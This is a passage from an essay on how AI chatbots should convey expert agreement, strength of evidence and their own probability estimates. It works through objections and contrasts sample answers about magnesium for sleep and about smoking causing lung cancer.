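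The most practical objection is length, since few people want three extra sentences after every answer. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to remove unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. A person facing a frightening diagnosis may also not want the odds, and Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude should gently find out what such a person wants to know.

Defenders of separate reporting can accept all this. A model needs to mention expert agreement, the strength of the evidence or its own probability only if the reader would otherwise assume something wrong about it. If experts agree, the evidence is strong and the claim is nearly certain, stating the claim plainly conveys all three. If the evidence is much weaker than the experts' agreement suggests, the model should say so. Most answers would need no addition, and the ones most likely to mislead people would need only a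 sentence or two.

A second worry is false balance. If every answer mentions how many experts disagree, readers may conclude that a question is open even when only a tiny minority dissents. This can happen when an answer reports only the disagreement. "97% of scientists accept this and 3% don't" makes it sound as if there were a 3% chance that the scientists are wrong. Adding that the evidence is overwhelming and the claim is nearly certain corrects that impression. But it is often better to leave the 3% out, since OpenAI's rule would give such a small and poorly supported view very little attention.

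Critics also fear that admitting uncertainty helps people who manufacture doubt. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades pointing to open questions about smoking. If a chatbot puts a claim at 99%, a campaigner can quote the figure as an admission that the claim might be false, and no wording can entirely prevent this.

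Separating the quantities still makes such campaigns somewhat harder. They usually take a real uncertainty about one thing and apply it to another, for instance by citing disagreement over how fast the planet will warm as a reason to doubt that humans are warming it. This is harder to do with an answer that specifies which part is settled and which isn't than with a general remark that "uncertainties remain". Hiding real uncertainty also helps these campaigns, because when it comes out, campaigners can rightly accuse the experts of concealment.

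The strongest objection to having a model report its own probability is that it may have no justification for the number. To check whether claims rated 65% are true about 65% of the time, to within 10 percentage points, a developer would need nearly 90 such claims that later research had settled. Collecting them is easy for trivia but could take many years for dietary supplements, because decisive trials are rare. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

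A model with no tested record in a field should drop precise probabilities first. It can still say "probably" or give a wide range, and it can admit that its figure is a rough judgment. If it can't honestly do even that, it can describe only the evidence and the experts' views, which don't depend on the model's calibration and which a reader can check against the studies.

### Three answers about magnesium and sleep

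Suppose a user asks whether magnesium helps with sleep, and a chatbot replies:

> Yes. Magnesium is an evidence-based sleep aid, and experts agree that it improves sleep.

The trials are small and inconsistent, and the researchers who reviewed them reached no such agreement. Below are three better answers, one for each policy. The percentages are illustrative, since no one has tested how often a model is right about supplements.

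**Expert positions only:**

> A 2021 review of trials in older adults found the evidence too poor for a firm recommendation, but suggested magnesium may be worth trying because it is cheap. In 2026, researchers still called the findings inconsistent.

**The model's own probability only:**

> Magnesium probably improves sleep in adults who sleep badly, but not by much. I think there is about a 65% chance that it helps them at all, and only about a 10% chance that most of them would notice the difference.

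**Agreement, evidence and probability:**

> Magnesium may help a little. I think there's about a 65% chance of any real benefit, but the trials are small and inconsistent, so new research could easily change that. In a trial of 155 adults, insomnia scores fell 1.6 points more with magnesium than with a placebo, on a scale from 0 to 28. Reviewers have found the evidence too weak for a firm recommendation.

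| What the reader learns about | Poor answer | Expert positions | Own probability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a benefit | Sounds nearly certain | Nothing definite | About 65% | About 65% |
| Strength of evidence | Sounds strong | Poor and inconsistent | Nothing | Small, inconsistent trials |
| Expert views | A false claim that they agree | No firm recommendation, but perhaps worth trying | Nothing | No firm recommendation |
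| Size of the benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Probably too small for most people to notice | 1.6 points out of 28 |

All three answers are much better than the original, and they differ less from one another than from it. Someone deciding whether to buy a cheap bottle of tablets would probably make the same choice after reading any of them. The choice of policy would matter more if the treatment were expensive or risky. None of the answers covers safety, and a good one would warn people with kidney disease, whose bodies can't easily get rid of extra magnesium.

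The answer that reports only expert positions is the easiest to check, because the user can look up the 2021 review. But it leaves the user to turn "too poor for a firm recommendation" into a probability, and people will arrive at very different ones. Some will take the phrase to mean that magnesium doesn't work.

The answer that gives only the model's probability is the quickest to act on, but it leaves the reader with nothing else to go on if the 65% is badly wrong. If a new trial finds no benefit, the reader may feel misled because the answer didn't show how little evidence the estimate rested on.

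The combined answer has 66 words, compared with 38 for each of the others, and takes about seven seconds longer to read, but it gives a reader who distrusts the 65% the trial result and the reviewers' opinion as well. The extra time seems worthwhile for a health question that someone may act on. A chatbot reading its answers aloud might reasonably stop after the second sentence and offer to read the rest.

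### When a plain assertion is better

The same treatment makes an answer worse if the claim is settled. Here are four replies to someone who asks whether smoking causes lung cancer:

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Expert positions | "The scientific consensus is that smoking causes lung cancer." |
| Own probability | "I'm more than 99.9% sure that smoking causes lung cancer." |
| All three | "Smoking almost certainly causes lung cancer. The evidence is very strong, and nearly all experts agree." |
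| Plain assertion | "Yes. Smoking causes lung cancer, and smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely to get it." |

All of these are accurate, but the first three address a doubt that the reader probably didn't have. Attributing the claim to scientists can make it sound like one side's opinion, and "99.9%" may make the reader wonder about the other 0.1%. The plain assertion instead states the size of the risk, which the reader may not know.

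OpenAI's 2025 rules include a different approach for a user who already believes something false. In its example, a user says the Earth is flat, and the model replies that the scientific consensus is that it is roughly a sphere. When the user explains that the horizon looks flat, the model points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. Mentioning the consensus first may be more polite than contradicting the user outright, but the ship is the better argument because the user can go to a harbour and watch. If the user simply insists, the model repeats that scientific consensus disagrees and doesn't try to persuade them, so a user who distrusts scientists learns nothing from the reply.

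A model still has to decide which claims are settled, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it states without qualification every claim it considers 99% likely, and its estimates are accurate, about ten in every thousand of those statements will be false. At 99.9%, about one will be. Ten errors per thousand are tolerable for the opening dates of bridges but not for drug doses, so the probability required for an unqualified statement should rise with the harm a mistake would do.

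The claim also has to be narrow enough to state as fact. A chatbot can say outright that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, but it should briefly describe the evidence if it makes the same claim about every vaccine.
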